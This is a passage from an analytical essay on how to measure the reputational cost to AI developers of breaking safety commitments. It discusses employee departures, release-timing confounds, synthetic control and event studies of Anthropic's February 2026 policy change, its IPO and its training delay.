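Some DeepMind staff may have left over a broken promise unrelated to safety. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. It had implicitly promised staff the freedom to do open-ended science, and losing them for breaking that promise is a reputational cost under the definition used here. A researcher studying safety promises would have to separate these departures from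 the rest.

When employees receive or sell shares can affect when they resign, which can make an unrelated event look like the cause. OpenAI's August 2026 tender offer closed eight days before the company announced its first training pause. Anyone who had waited for the sale before resigning would have left at about the time of the announcement. A researcher could compare resignations among employees who had just sold shares with those among employees who had none to sell. If only the sellers left, the pause was probably not the reason.

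Shares can also keep distrustful employees in place. National Law Review reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Before dilution from new shares, a $4 million grant from March 2025 would have grown to almost $25 million. An employee with most of those shares still unvested would need a very strong reason to resign. The rise in share value also weakens Amodei's argument, reported in Fortune (2025), that staff who refused $100 million offers from Meta showed a loyalty that money can't buy. Some may have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more than Meta's offers.

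xAI's staff may have stayed for similar reasons. In August 2026, months after the Grok image scandal, a recruiter ranked it third among the companies whose employees are hardest to hire away, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Thai news site RYT9. That could mean that they trusted xAI, or that leaving would have cost them too much.

Who a developer employs can also affect its departure rate. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior jobs make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring. If 15 percent of junior and 8 percent of senior staff leave each year, cutting the junior share from 40 to 20 percent lowers the overall rate from 10.8 to 9.4 percent without any change in trust. Motives may be changing too. According to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Amodei warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather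 than the mission. Such people have less reason to leave over a broken safety promise, so the same breach might cause fewer resignations in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

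## Separating reputational loss from the effect of model releases

A new model can change every proxy covered so far. Users download the developer's app, businesses send it more work, buyers bid more for its private shares and engineers want to work there. If the developer breaks a promise in the same month, the loss of trust and the effect of the release arrive as a single number:

Observed change = reputational effect + own releases + rivals' releases + general growth + noise

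Suppose a developer's weekly users rise by 2 percent in the month after a scandal. A researcher estimates that general growth would have added 4 percentage points, that the developer's new model added 3, and that a rival's new model took away 2. The estimated reputational effect is then 2 − 4 − 3 + 2, or −3 points, even though users rose. But if each of the three estimates has a standard error of 1.5 points and random noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the result has a standard error of 2.8 points, barely smaller than the estimated loss.

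### How often a release falls inside the event window

If releases arrive at random with an average gap of g days, the chance that a window of L days contains no release is e^(−L/g). With an average gap of 14 days, that chance is 81 percent for a three-day window and 46 percent for an 11-day window.

The gaps between releases in the table below come from 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), which counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January 1 and September 22, 2026. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more. The 2023 figure is from a chart that circulated on X.

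| Releases counted | Average gap | Three-day window free | 11-day window free |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | 73 days | 96% | 86% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | 19 days | 85% | 56% |
| Example above | 14 days | 81% | 46% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese developers, 2026 | 6.3 days | 62% | 17% |

None of these counts includes Google, Meta or xAI. The relevant row depends on the proxy. Chinese models compete directly for traffic on OpenRouter, but they probably have little effect on American downloads of ChatGPT.

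The formula fits the two American companies fairly well. They released 14 major models on 12 different days from February 5 to September 22, so 86 percent of three-day windows and 53 percent of 11-day windows contained no major release from either company. Across the whole industry, though, releases come in clusters. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) says Google's Gemini 3 set off a series of launches by rivals in late 2025. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first three days of September 2026. Altman attributed this partly to everyone coming back from their summer holidays.

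When releases cluster, more windows have none than if the same number of releases were spread out. But a window with any releases may have four, too close together for a researcher to estimate their effects separately.

Developers also choose their release dates, which is a more serious problem than the frequency of releases. A company that expects bad press can bring a launch forward or delay it until the story has faded. Releases would then fall near scandals more or less often than they would by chance, and averaging over many scandals would not remove the bias. Governments influence the dates too. Reuters' *Factbox-Major AI models at a glance* (2026) attributes a delay in GPT-5.6's release to US national security concerns.

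Even a period without major model releases can be a poor window for measuring reputational loss, because the reasons for the lull may also affect a developer's valuation. OpenAI announced its first training pause on August 18, during a gap of more than five weeks between major OpenAI and Anthropic releases. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, connected the lull with government plans to vet new models and with the industry's own discussion of slowing down. Investors who worried about those things would have marked down OpenAI whether or not they trusted it.

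Some releases have no single date. According to DemandSphere, which tracks new models, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security specialists on September 30, with paying customers to follow later. Investors could react that day, but most users could not yet try the model.

### What releases do to share prices

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measured how US stocks responded to 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. It tracked AI use with a weekly index built from OpenRouter's records of tokens, spending and active users. A stock's AI exposure was how strongly its returns had moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after adjusting for the overall market's movements. The paper ranked about 3,400 stocks by their exposure before each release, then compared the returns of the top and bottom fifths.

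From the day of a release to the fifth trading day after it, the most exposed stocks beat the least exposed by 1.73 percentage points on average. Adjusting for company size, recent performance and other known influences on returns cut the gap to 0.93 points, with a t-statistic of 1.80, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 36 releases by other developers, the adjusted gap was 0.25 points and indistinguishable from zero.

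Measured from five trading days before the releases, the gap reached about 3.5 points, and roughly half of it opened before release day. Investors may have heard rumours, or developers may have announced their plans early. Either way, a measurement window that closes the day before a launch still includes some of the launch's effect.

These results are less precise than they look, because the standard errors treat the 29 releases as independent even though some of their windows overlap. Eight of the windows also contain the next release on the list. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, came out a day apart.

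Subtracting the return on a technology index would not solve the problem, because the average exposure of technology stocks was close to zero. Retailers had the highest exposure of any industry, while the chip designer AMD was among the companies with the most negative exposure. The gap between exposed and unexposed stocks also persisted outside weeks with a frontier release, at 0.34 points a week compared with 0.60 across all weeks. The equation therefore needs a separate term for general growth in AI.

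The study does not directly measure effects on a developer's own share price, since three of the five developers had no publicly traded shares. But effects of about a percentage point are as large as some of the reputational losses researchers try to detect.

### What releases do to users' opinions

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to find which AI models each post mentioned and to classify its attitude as positive, neutral or negative. To check the classifications, three people labelled 150 posts by hand, and the language model matched their majority label 82 percent of the time.

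The analysis compared equal periods before and after each of 35 releases. The periods ranged from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 days for xAI, depending on how often the developer released models. The table gives the changes in percentage points for six releases.

| Release | Share of positive posts | Share of negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
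| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Seventeen of the 35 releases coincided with a statistically significant shift, compared with about two expected by chance. A scandal that raised the share of negative posts by 5 percentage points would therefore be hard to distinguish from an ordinary release. The true number of shifts may be lower than 17, because the tests treat every post as independent even though the same people post repeatedly.

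When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, which many users had built into their work or regarded as a companion, and they complained about a forced upgrade. Some of the 10-point rise in negative posts was therefore a real loss of trust in OpenAI. A researcher who subtracted the whole rise as a "release effect" would remove part of the reputational loss.

The release of Claude 4.1 may have had almost nothing to do with the criticism attributed to it. Anthropic acknowledged a bug that had made the model perform worse from August 28 to 31, 2025, and some users accused the company of refusing to admit that the problem continued. The method attributes those posts to the release because they fall within the 55 days after it.

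The release of DeepSeek R1 changed who was posting about DeepSeek's models. The number of posts rose from 119 to 2,253, largely because newcomers tried the service and ran into outages. The average attitude got much worse, but perhaps none of the earlier users had changed their minds.

The share of negative posts about OpenAI also rose by about 0.117 points a week over the three years, so comparing the 46 days before any date with the 46 days after it would show an increase of about 0.8 points even if nothing happened on that date. Reddit users are more technically minded than most customers, so they may react unusually strongly to a new model.

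### Short windows and release controls

A short event window is the simplest remedy, and it suits share prices, which usually react fast but can be slow. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but American share prices did not react sharply until January 27, so a three-day window around the release would have missed the reaction. Customers take longer still. Weekly removals of the ChatGPT app peaked more than a week after OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and cancellations by business customers can take a year.

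For slower proxies, a researcher can use the total across all of a developer's models, so that customers who move from its old model to its new one don't count as a loss. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, it falls by 11 percent in a normal week. The OpenRouter data in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* suggest that totals by developer are much steadier. On average, 35 percent of the ten models with the most tokens were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 85 percent of the ten leading developers.

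Release controls estimate the usual effect of a launch and subtract it, but this is imprecise because launches differ so much. In the Reddit study, the six Claude releases from Claude 3 onwards lowered the share of negative posts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If a scandal coincided with the next release, subtracting this average would leave a standard error of about 6.9 points in the estimate of the scandal's effect. The minimum detectable effect would be about 19 points, which is larger than the shift after DeepSeek R1.

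Releases can also come with price changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40 percent less than its predecessor, and OpenAI halved its prices with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to 新智元. Earlier launches at unchanged prices would be a poor basis for estimating the effect of those two.

If a developer launches a model early because of a scandal, the launch is one of the scandal's consequences. Researchers can subtract the launch's benefit to estimate the harm before the company responded, or leave it in to estimate the harm that remained. Either estimate is legitimate, but they have to specify which one they are making. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six days after signing the Pentagon contract, but that timing alone is not evidence that it changed its schedule.

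### Why a rival is a poor control

Difference-in-differences removes general growth only if the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The obvious comparison for an AI developer is another AI developer, which is usually the wrong choice:

| | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the scandal | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Rival | 20% | 22% | +2 points |
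| Difference-in-differences | | | −4 points |

The developer lost two points, but the comparison shows four because it counts each departing customer twice, once as the developer's loss and once as the rival's gain. If the rival gains a fraction s of the lost customers, the method multiplies the true loss by 1 + s. Halving the result, as the study of Tesla's sales did, is correct only when s is 1. If four rivals each gained half a point, comparing the developer with one of them would show a loss of 2.5 points, and halving that would give 1.25 when the true loss is 2.

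Every number in the table would be the same if the developer had suffered no reputational loss and the rival had instead won two percentage points of market share by launching a better model.

A scandal that damages trust in the whole industry biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too low, because the rival loses customers as well. A researcher who doesn't know whether customers are switching or giving up on chatbots can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Data on individual customers would help, since they show where people went. Comparing numbers of users instead of market shares would also help, because shares always add up to 100 percent, so one company's loss always appears as a gain for others.

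A comparison with a company outside the AI market, such as a music service, would avoid this problem. It would account for influences such as the season and the day of the week, but it would not show how fast a chatbot would otherwise have grown.

### Synthetic control

Synthetic control replaces the single comparison company with a weighted mix. The researcher chooses weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, so that the mix follows the affected company as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards:

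Effect = actual outcome − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ)

Each Y is another company's outcome, and each w is its weight. Suppose that for a year before a scandal, a developer's monthly growth matches a weighted average of two other services' growth, with 60 percent of the weight on the first and 40 percent on the second. After the scandal, the two services grow by 5 and 10 percent, so the weighted average is 7 percent. If the developer grows by 4 percent, the estimated effect of the scandal is −3 percentage points.

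The method works badly for frontier developers because there are few of them. To judge whether a gap is unusual, researchers normally repeat the calculation for each comparison company as if it had had the scandal. With five comparison companies, there are six gaps to rank, so the smallest possible p-value is one in six, or 17 percent. Reaching 5 percent requires at least 19 comparison companies, most of which would have to be small developers or companies in other industries.

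A weighted average of rivals also can't exceed its largest member, so no average of smaller services can match ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Using growth rates instead solves this for ChatGPT, but not for a company that is growing faster than all its rivals, as Claude probably was in early 2026. Finally, if rivals gain the customers whom the developer loses, the average rises and the estimated loss is too large.

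### Comparisons between regions or user groups

Researchers can compare groups of one developer's customers, as the Tesla study compared Democratic and Republican counties, instead of comparing the developer with its rivals. If a release reaches every group on the same day, its effect largely cancels out.

Comparing Democrats with Republicans measures only the difference between their reactions to a scandal. If 4 percent of Democrats and 3 percent of Republicans cancel because of it, the comparison shows an effect of 1 percentage point, although the average loss is about 3.5 percent. The difference is a useful minimum for the loss among Democrats if no Republicans reacted positively. If Republicans had instead subscribed in support, the difference would be larger than either group's reaction.

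The groups may also respond differently to the release. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that enthusiasm for Claude 4 came largely from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If programmers were also the people most upset by a scandal, a comparison between them and other users would again mix the effect of the scandal with the effect of the release.

Unequal access to a new model can help separate its effect from reputational loss. During the weeks when only security specialists could use Gemini 4 Argon, ordinary customers' behavior could not have reflected its quality, though they might have stayed with Google in anticipation of getting access. An interruption in access could also show what a model is worth to its developer. Roby, a newsletter writer, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back on July 1 after a 19-day government suspension. The fall and recovery in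 use would give an estimate of the model's effect, unless the suspension made customers distrust Anthropic.

### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing or releasing more dangerous models if its safeguards were inadequate. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and had set it apart from its competitors. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic presented many of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not clearly show when a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone.

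The change was less abrupt than some headlines suggested. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk. A footnote in the earlier policy already let the company relax its standards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and anyone who agreed with them had less trust to lose on February 24.

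Other people did lose trust. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. But this evidence concerns commentators and researchers, who are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, and it doesn't show whether the loss of trust cost the company money.

The company's dispute with the Pentagon makes its reputational loss especially hard to measure. Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, shows that the dispute began weeks before the policy change and that Defense Secretary Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the day of the change. The table combines Hendrix's dates with model releases listed by Epoch AI, *AI Model Tracker* and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*.

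| Date in 2026 | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Model releases |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | – | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| February 17 | – | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| February 19 | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| February 24 | New safety policy; Hegseth's ultimatum | – |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses | Google's Nano Banana 2 image model |
| February 27 | Trump bans Anthropic from federal agencies; OpenAI signs its contract | – |
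| March 3 | – | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| March 4 | Formal designation as a supply-chain risk | – |
| March 5 | Amodei apologises for a leaked internal post | GPT-5.4 |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues the government | – |
| March 26 | A judge blocks the ban and the designation | – |

A three-day window around February 24 contains no major model release, yet it still can't isolate the policy change because it includes the ultimatum. An 11-day window also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's refusal, the government's ban and OpenAI's contract. For this event, the equation needs extra terms:

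Observed change = policy change + refusal + government action + OpenAI's contract + releases + general growth + noise

The policy change and the refusal probably had opposite effects on the same people's opinion of Anthropic. Someone who valued the company for its principles might have thought less of it after the policy change on Tuesday and more of it after the refusal on Thursday. The net change in its reputation over the week could be positive even if the policy change did lasting damage.

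The government's action may have had little immediate effect on ordinary sales. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts", and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, as Fortune (2026) reported. This makes reputational loss a little easier to isolate, but several other effects remain unknown.

Usage data from those weeks rule out a mass departure. Claude's downloads rose sharply from Friday, February 27, and the app reached first place in Apple's US chart the next day. However, Sensor Tower's widely quoted daily changes begin on that Friday, after Anthropic's refusal. Data from the preceding Tuesday to Thursday would have been the most informative, though even they would reflect news of the ultimatum.

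Effects estimated from monthly figures depend too heavily on the assumed trend. Apptopia's estimates put Claude at 1.5 percent of US daily chatbot users in January, nearly 4 percent in February and about 10 percent in March. If Claude had gained the same number of points in March as in February, it would have reached about 6.5 percent, so the combined effect of all the events would be +3.5 points. If it had instead grown by the same proportion, it would have reached about 10 percent, and the combined effect would be roughly zero. Two months are too few to choose between these trends, and neither trend separates the effect of the policy change from that of the other events.

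Claude's growth had strong causes that predated the dispute. Willison (2026) writes in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that coding agents became reliable enough for daily use with the models of November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) describes surging sales, several viral products and a large funding round before the government acted.

Share data are even less useful, because Anthropic was private. Its February funding round valued it at $380 billion, and by about April 1 brokers were seeing bids at about $600 billion. If the policy change had permanently reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the bids would otherwise have been at about $632 billion, and nobody could have predicted them accurately enough to notice the $32 billion difference.

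Measuring over a longer period to capture slower reactions would also take in more events. Anthropic put further versions of the policy into effect on April 2, April 29 and May 26, and, as the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out a week apart in April. However, first reactions may not last. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it.

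The best available approach would be to ask people for their reasons, because download counts and share prices can't separate the effects of two events on the same day. Anthropic could compare how often safety researchers and other engineers accepted its job offers before and after February 24, and ask those who declined whether the policy had influenced them. Cancellation surveys could separate customers who mentioned the pause commitment from those who mentioned the Pentagon. People don't always know or admit why they declined or cancelled, though, and the surveys would miss those who never applied or subscribed.

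## Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Investors now trade them all day at public prices, which removes the problems of fixed tender prices and stale estimates. Anthropic is the first publicly traded American company whose whole business is frontier AI. A loss of trust in it should therefore be fully reflected in its share price, whereas Microsoft's share price reflects only a small part of any loss at OpenAI.

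### The price path

Anthropic sold its new shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Prices marked "about" in the table are calculated from a later price and its percentage change.

| Date | Closing price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17% from the offer price |
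| November 20 | About $88.90 | −8.5% |
| November 23 | About $87.50 | −1.6% |
| November 24 | About $81.90 | −6.4% |
| November 25 | About $82.80 | +1.1% |
| November 27 | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| December 1 | About $110.80 | +4.1% |
| December 2 | $111.78 | +0.9% |
| December 3 | About $121.00 | +8.3% |

*Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) links the second-day fall to a broad retreat from AI stocks. By November 24 the shares were below the offer price, and an investor quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) thought that price had probably been too high. The shares hit their lowest price, $73.85, that week.

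Some published prices carry the wrong date or label. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives $119.68 as the close on December 3, but the article appeared about three hours before trading ended. A Chinese business newspaper dates the same day's 8.3 percent gain to December 4, because it was already that date in China (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026)). An event study that used the wrong date could easily attribute a gain to news that came after it.

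### The statement of November 18

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement brought no fine or repair costs, so any loss it caused would have been almost purely reputational.

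There is no market price from before the statement. The nearest substitute is an estimate of $88.55 a share for November 3, from Nasdaq Private Market's *Anthropic Stock*. The offer price was 6 percent below that estimate and the first close was 10 percent above it, so the statement's apparent effect depends on which of the two prices a researcher uses.

Neither the offer price nor the first-day gain is a good measure of reputational cost. Anthropic set the offer price on the day of the statement, when investors had probably already placed many of their orders. The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, which suggests strong demand but doesn't show what demand would have been without the statement. The first-day gain may partly reflect a low offer price, because companies often sell new shares for less than they expect the market to pay so that the sale succeeds.

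The 16 percent fall over the next three sessions is no better as evidence, because investors knew about the statement before trading began. A longer price history won't help, since every price in it comes after the statement.

### Measuring the reaction to the training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He made the announcement in a long essay in which he also called for the industry to slow down and for stricter regulation. The shares rose 15.86 percent that day. The most obvious explanation is that investors rewarded Anthropic for being careful.

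The standard method starts with the expected return, and six sessions are too few to estimate it. The first session has no previous close, which leaves five daily returns. On November 27 Anthropic rose 11 percent while the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent. On November 23 it fell 1.6 percent although the index was up about 4 percent in the afternoon (Moadel 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). A line through these two days would give a market sensitivity, b, of about −5, which would absurdly imply that Anthropic's shares fall 5 percent whenever the market rises 1 percent.

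A researcher therefore has to assume a value for b. With b = 1 and a = 0, the abnormal return on November 30 is 15.86 − 0.65, or 15.2 percent. The market rose only 0.65 percent that day, so the abnormal return would still be 13.9 percent with b = 3. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, counting options and other claims, so the gain of $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion to its implied valuation.

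The five earlier returns have a standard deviation of 7.7 percent. The abnormal return is twice that, but with only five observations, statistical significance requires 2.8 standard deviations rather than the usual two. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 percent to a gain of 36 percent, so even a $260 billion rise is compatible with no effect.

Armour and colleagues ended their estimation period two days before the news. Doing the same here would exclude Friday, November 27. The other four returns have a standard deviation of 4.4 percent, so the same gain would be 3.5 times the standard deviation, above the threshold of 3.2 for four observations. The result is therefore significant only if November 27 is excluded.

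### Did investors reward caution?

The timing somewhat supports the idea. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. They gained another 8 percent later in the day. Investors may have needed a few hours to read and assess a 4,000-word essay, but the later rise could also have had other causes.

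According to Nolan, rumours spread in the industry over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. A set of cryptography papers dated November 30 did contain discoveries by one of Anthropic's internal models, but the internet company Cloudflare said the discoveries were theoretical and did not affect systems in use.

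Other share price movements that day fit the encryption explanation, and a six-week training delay would not explain them. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports gains of 10 percent at Palo Alto Networks and 8 percent at CrowdStrike, two cybersecurity companies that could sell more if old encryption needed replacing. Shares in companies linked to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

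The pattern recurred on December 3, after US agencies confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Around midday, Palo Alto Networks was up 17 percent and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was down 8.5 percent. Anthropic closed 8.3 percent higher without announcing another delay. This is the best evidence that news about encryption could raise Anthropic's share price by itself.

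The S&P 500 is a poor benchmark for November 30 because the gains were concentrated in technology. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes big AI stocks regaining earlier losses. Alphabet, Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia, Seagate and Western Digital rose by an average of 6.7 percent. Subtracting that average leaves Anthropic with a gain of 9 percent, only 1.2 times its standard deviation. This probably subtracts too much, because news reports tend to name the stocks that moved most, and Alphabet had good news of its own about a Gemini model.

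Micron and Nvidia both fell after Amodei's September essay, which called for slower AI development. On November 30 he repeated that call and also delayed a model, yet Micron rose 6.7 percent and Nvidia 1.4 percent. Investors may have become used to his warnings, but it is hard to argue that his essay was the main reason AI shares moved that day.

**Index funds.** MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on November 30. Funds that track those indexes have to buy at about that time, whatever their managers think of the company. Dina cites an estimate that by the end of the year such funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares offered. Thirty percent of the 1.127 billion shares sold is about 340 million, or roughly three days' trading at December 3's volume.

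Index buying fits the continued rise during the day, but it is a weak explanation for the whole gain. Investors had known about the inclusion for at least six days and could have bought in advance. If temporary demand had pushed up the price, some of the gain would probably also have disappeared afterwards, but the shares rose again on each of the next three days. That test is imperfect because traders could still hope for further index purchases, as Nasdaq was due to name the new members of the Nasdaq-100 on December 11.

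Investors could readily buy only a small part of Anthropic's stock. The company had about 13.1 billion shares outstanding before trading began, according to StockAnalysis' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Price, Chart & News*, and it sold about 9 percent of them in the offering. Those shares were worth $104 billion at the November 27 close. The $260 billion rise in Anthropic's valuation the next trading day was two and a half times that amount. A small supply makes the price react more to any increase in demand, though it doesn't cause a rise itself. It also makes it harder for sceptics to borrow shares and bet against the company.

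Anthropic rose about 15 percent on November 30, which is roughly the sum of a typical 6.7 percent gain in AI stocks and an 8.3 percent gain on a day of encryption news. These two figures come from different days and overlap, so they can't be used to divide up the gain, but they show that the rise can be explained without any reward for caution.

Even if the delay raised the share price, greater trust may not have been the reason. Investors who had heard the encryption rumours may have concluded that Anthropic's models were powerful enough to need extra security, in which case the delay would have affected the price in the same way as a capability release. Others may have expected Amodei's proposed regulation to burden competitors more than Anthropic.

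The direct cost of the delay was small by comparison. Suppose the new model would have added 10 percent to Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter. Six weeks without it would have cost about $800 million in sales, or 0.3 percent of the $260 billion gain. An investor who disliked the delay would have worried more about a rival getting ahead than about the lost sales. The rise makes a very large penalty for caution unlikely, but it could easily mask a penalty of 5 percent.

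### What will improve with time

By early December 2027, Anthropic will have 260 daily returns, as many as Armour and colleagues used. If the daily standard deviation is 1 percent for the market and 4 percent for Anthropic's abnormal returns, the standard error of b is 2 with five returns and 0.25 with 260. This precision matters most when the whole market is moving. An error of 2 in b changes the estimated abnormal return by 8 points on a day when the market rises 4 percent, but by only 1.3 points on a day like November 30.

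The supply of shares should grow too. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, mentions 180-day lock-ups, agreements that stop existing shareholders from selling straight after a listing. If the 180 days run from the offering, the lock-ups end in mid-May 2027. The price should then depend less on a small group of buyers, though the end of the lock-ups could itself lower the price. Anyone studying a scandal that month would have to separate the effect of lost trust from that of employees selling shares for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house. Before then, futures on Anthropic shares are due to start trading on December 21, giving sceptics another way to bet against the company.

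Traded shares also allow much shorter event windows. If volatility were constant throughout the trading day, a daily standard deviation of 7.7 percent would imply a half-hour standard deviation of about 2.1 percent and a minimum detectable loss of about 6 percent. A researcher could then separate the effect of a scandal at 11 a.m. from that of a model release at 2 p.m., which was impossible with private share prices. Shorter windows would not have helped on November 30, because the weekend's rumours and Amodei's essay both affected the opening price.

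Large losses will remain much easier to detect than ordinary ones. The British companies that wronged their customers or investors lost 2.3 percent of their value to reputational damage. A loss of that size at a single company would be detectable over three days only if the daily standard deviation of its abnormal returns were below 0.5 percent. The shares of a fast-growing AI developer are very unlikely ever to be that steady. With a daily standard deviation of 3 percent, the minimum detectable loss is 14.5 percent, or about $280 billion at the November 30 valuation.

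Even with more data, a change in share price can reflect several pieces of news at once. On December 4 Anthropic's shares hit a record $124.17 and had fallen to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., 17 minutes after the market opened (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026). AI stocks fell broadly that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and that Nvidia would file its accounts late. Stalled revenue at OpenAI could be good for Anthropic if customers were switching to it, or bad if demand for AI was weakening. If there had been a scandal at Anthropic that morning, its effect on the share price would have been very hard to isolate.

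### Checking older measures against the filings

Anthropic's prospectus and future quarterly reports can show how well the substitutes worked while it was private. Brokered prices can already be compared with later ones. In April 2026 they implied a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, which might have reflected little more than the scarcity of Anthropic's shares. A month later, investors bought new shares at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*. The brokered prices were therefore close to what large investors would pay the company itself.

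Nasdaq Private Market's estimate for November 3 was also within 10 percent of both the offer price and the first close. That was an easy test, because Anthropic had filed its registration statement a week earlier. A harder test is whether private prices moved on the right dates. Companies preparing to list often disclose how they valued their shares when granting them to staff. If Anthropic's filings include these valuations for February and March, researchers could compare them with platform prices around the company's policy change and the Pentagon dispute.

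Revenue provides a check on customer counts. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second. The share of businesses paying Anthropic in Ramp's data grew by 76 percent from January to April, and Indagari's count of paying consumers grew by about 75 percent from January to June. The periods differ, but both measures seem to have missed much of the revenue growth, probably because existing customers spent more.

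The filings could also show how much Ramp's index misses by not counting purchases through cloud providers. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary, cites AOL as reporting that the cloud platforms of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft generated about 48 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue. If the prospectus confirms this, payment records under Anthropic's own name could miss nearly half its sales.

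Calculating a departure rate requires a current staff count. The Information put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May, while StockAnalysis lists 5,300 employees in November. If 30 people left in a month, the departure rate would be 1 percent using the May count and 0.6 percent using the November count. A researcher who used the May count after the company had grown could mistake the effect of rapid hiring for a rise in the resignation rate.

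### SpaceX's shares as a measure of xAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. Its shares therefore have no market price from before the scandal to compare against, and Anthropic's shares have the same problem for the November 18 statement.

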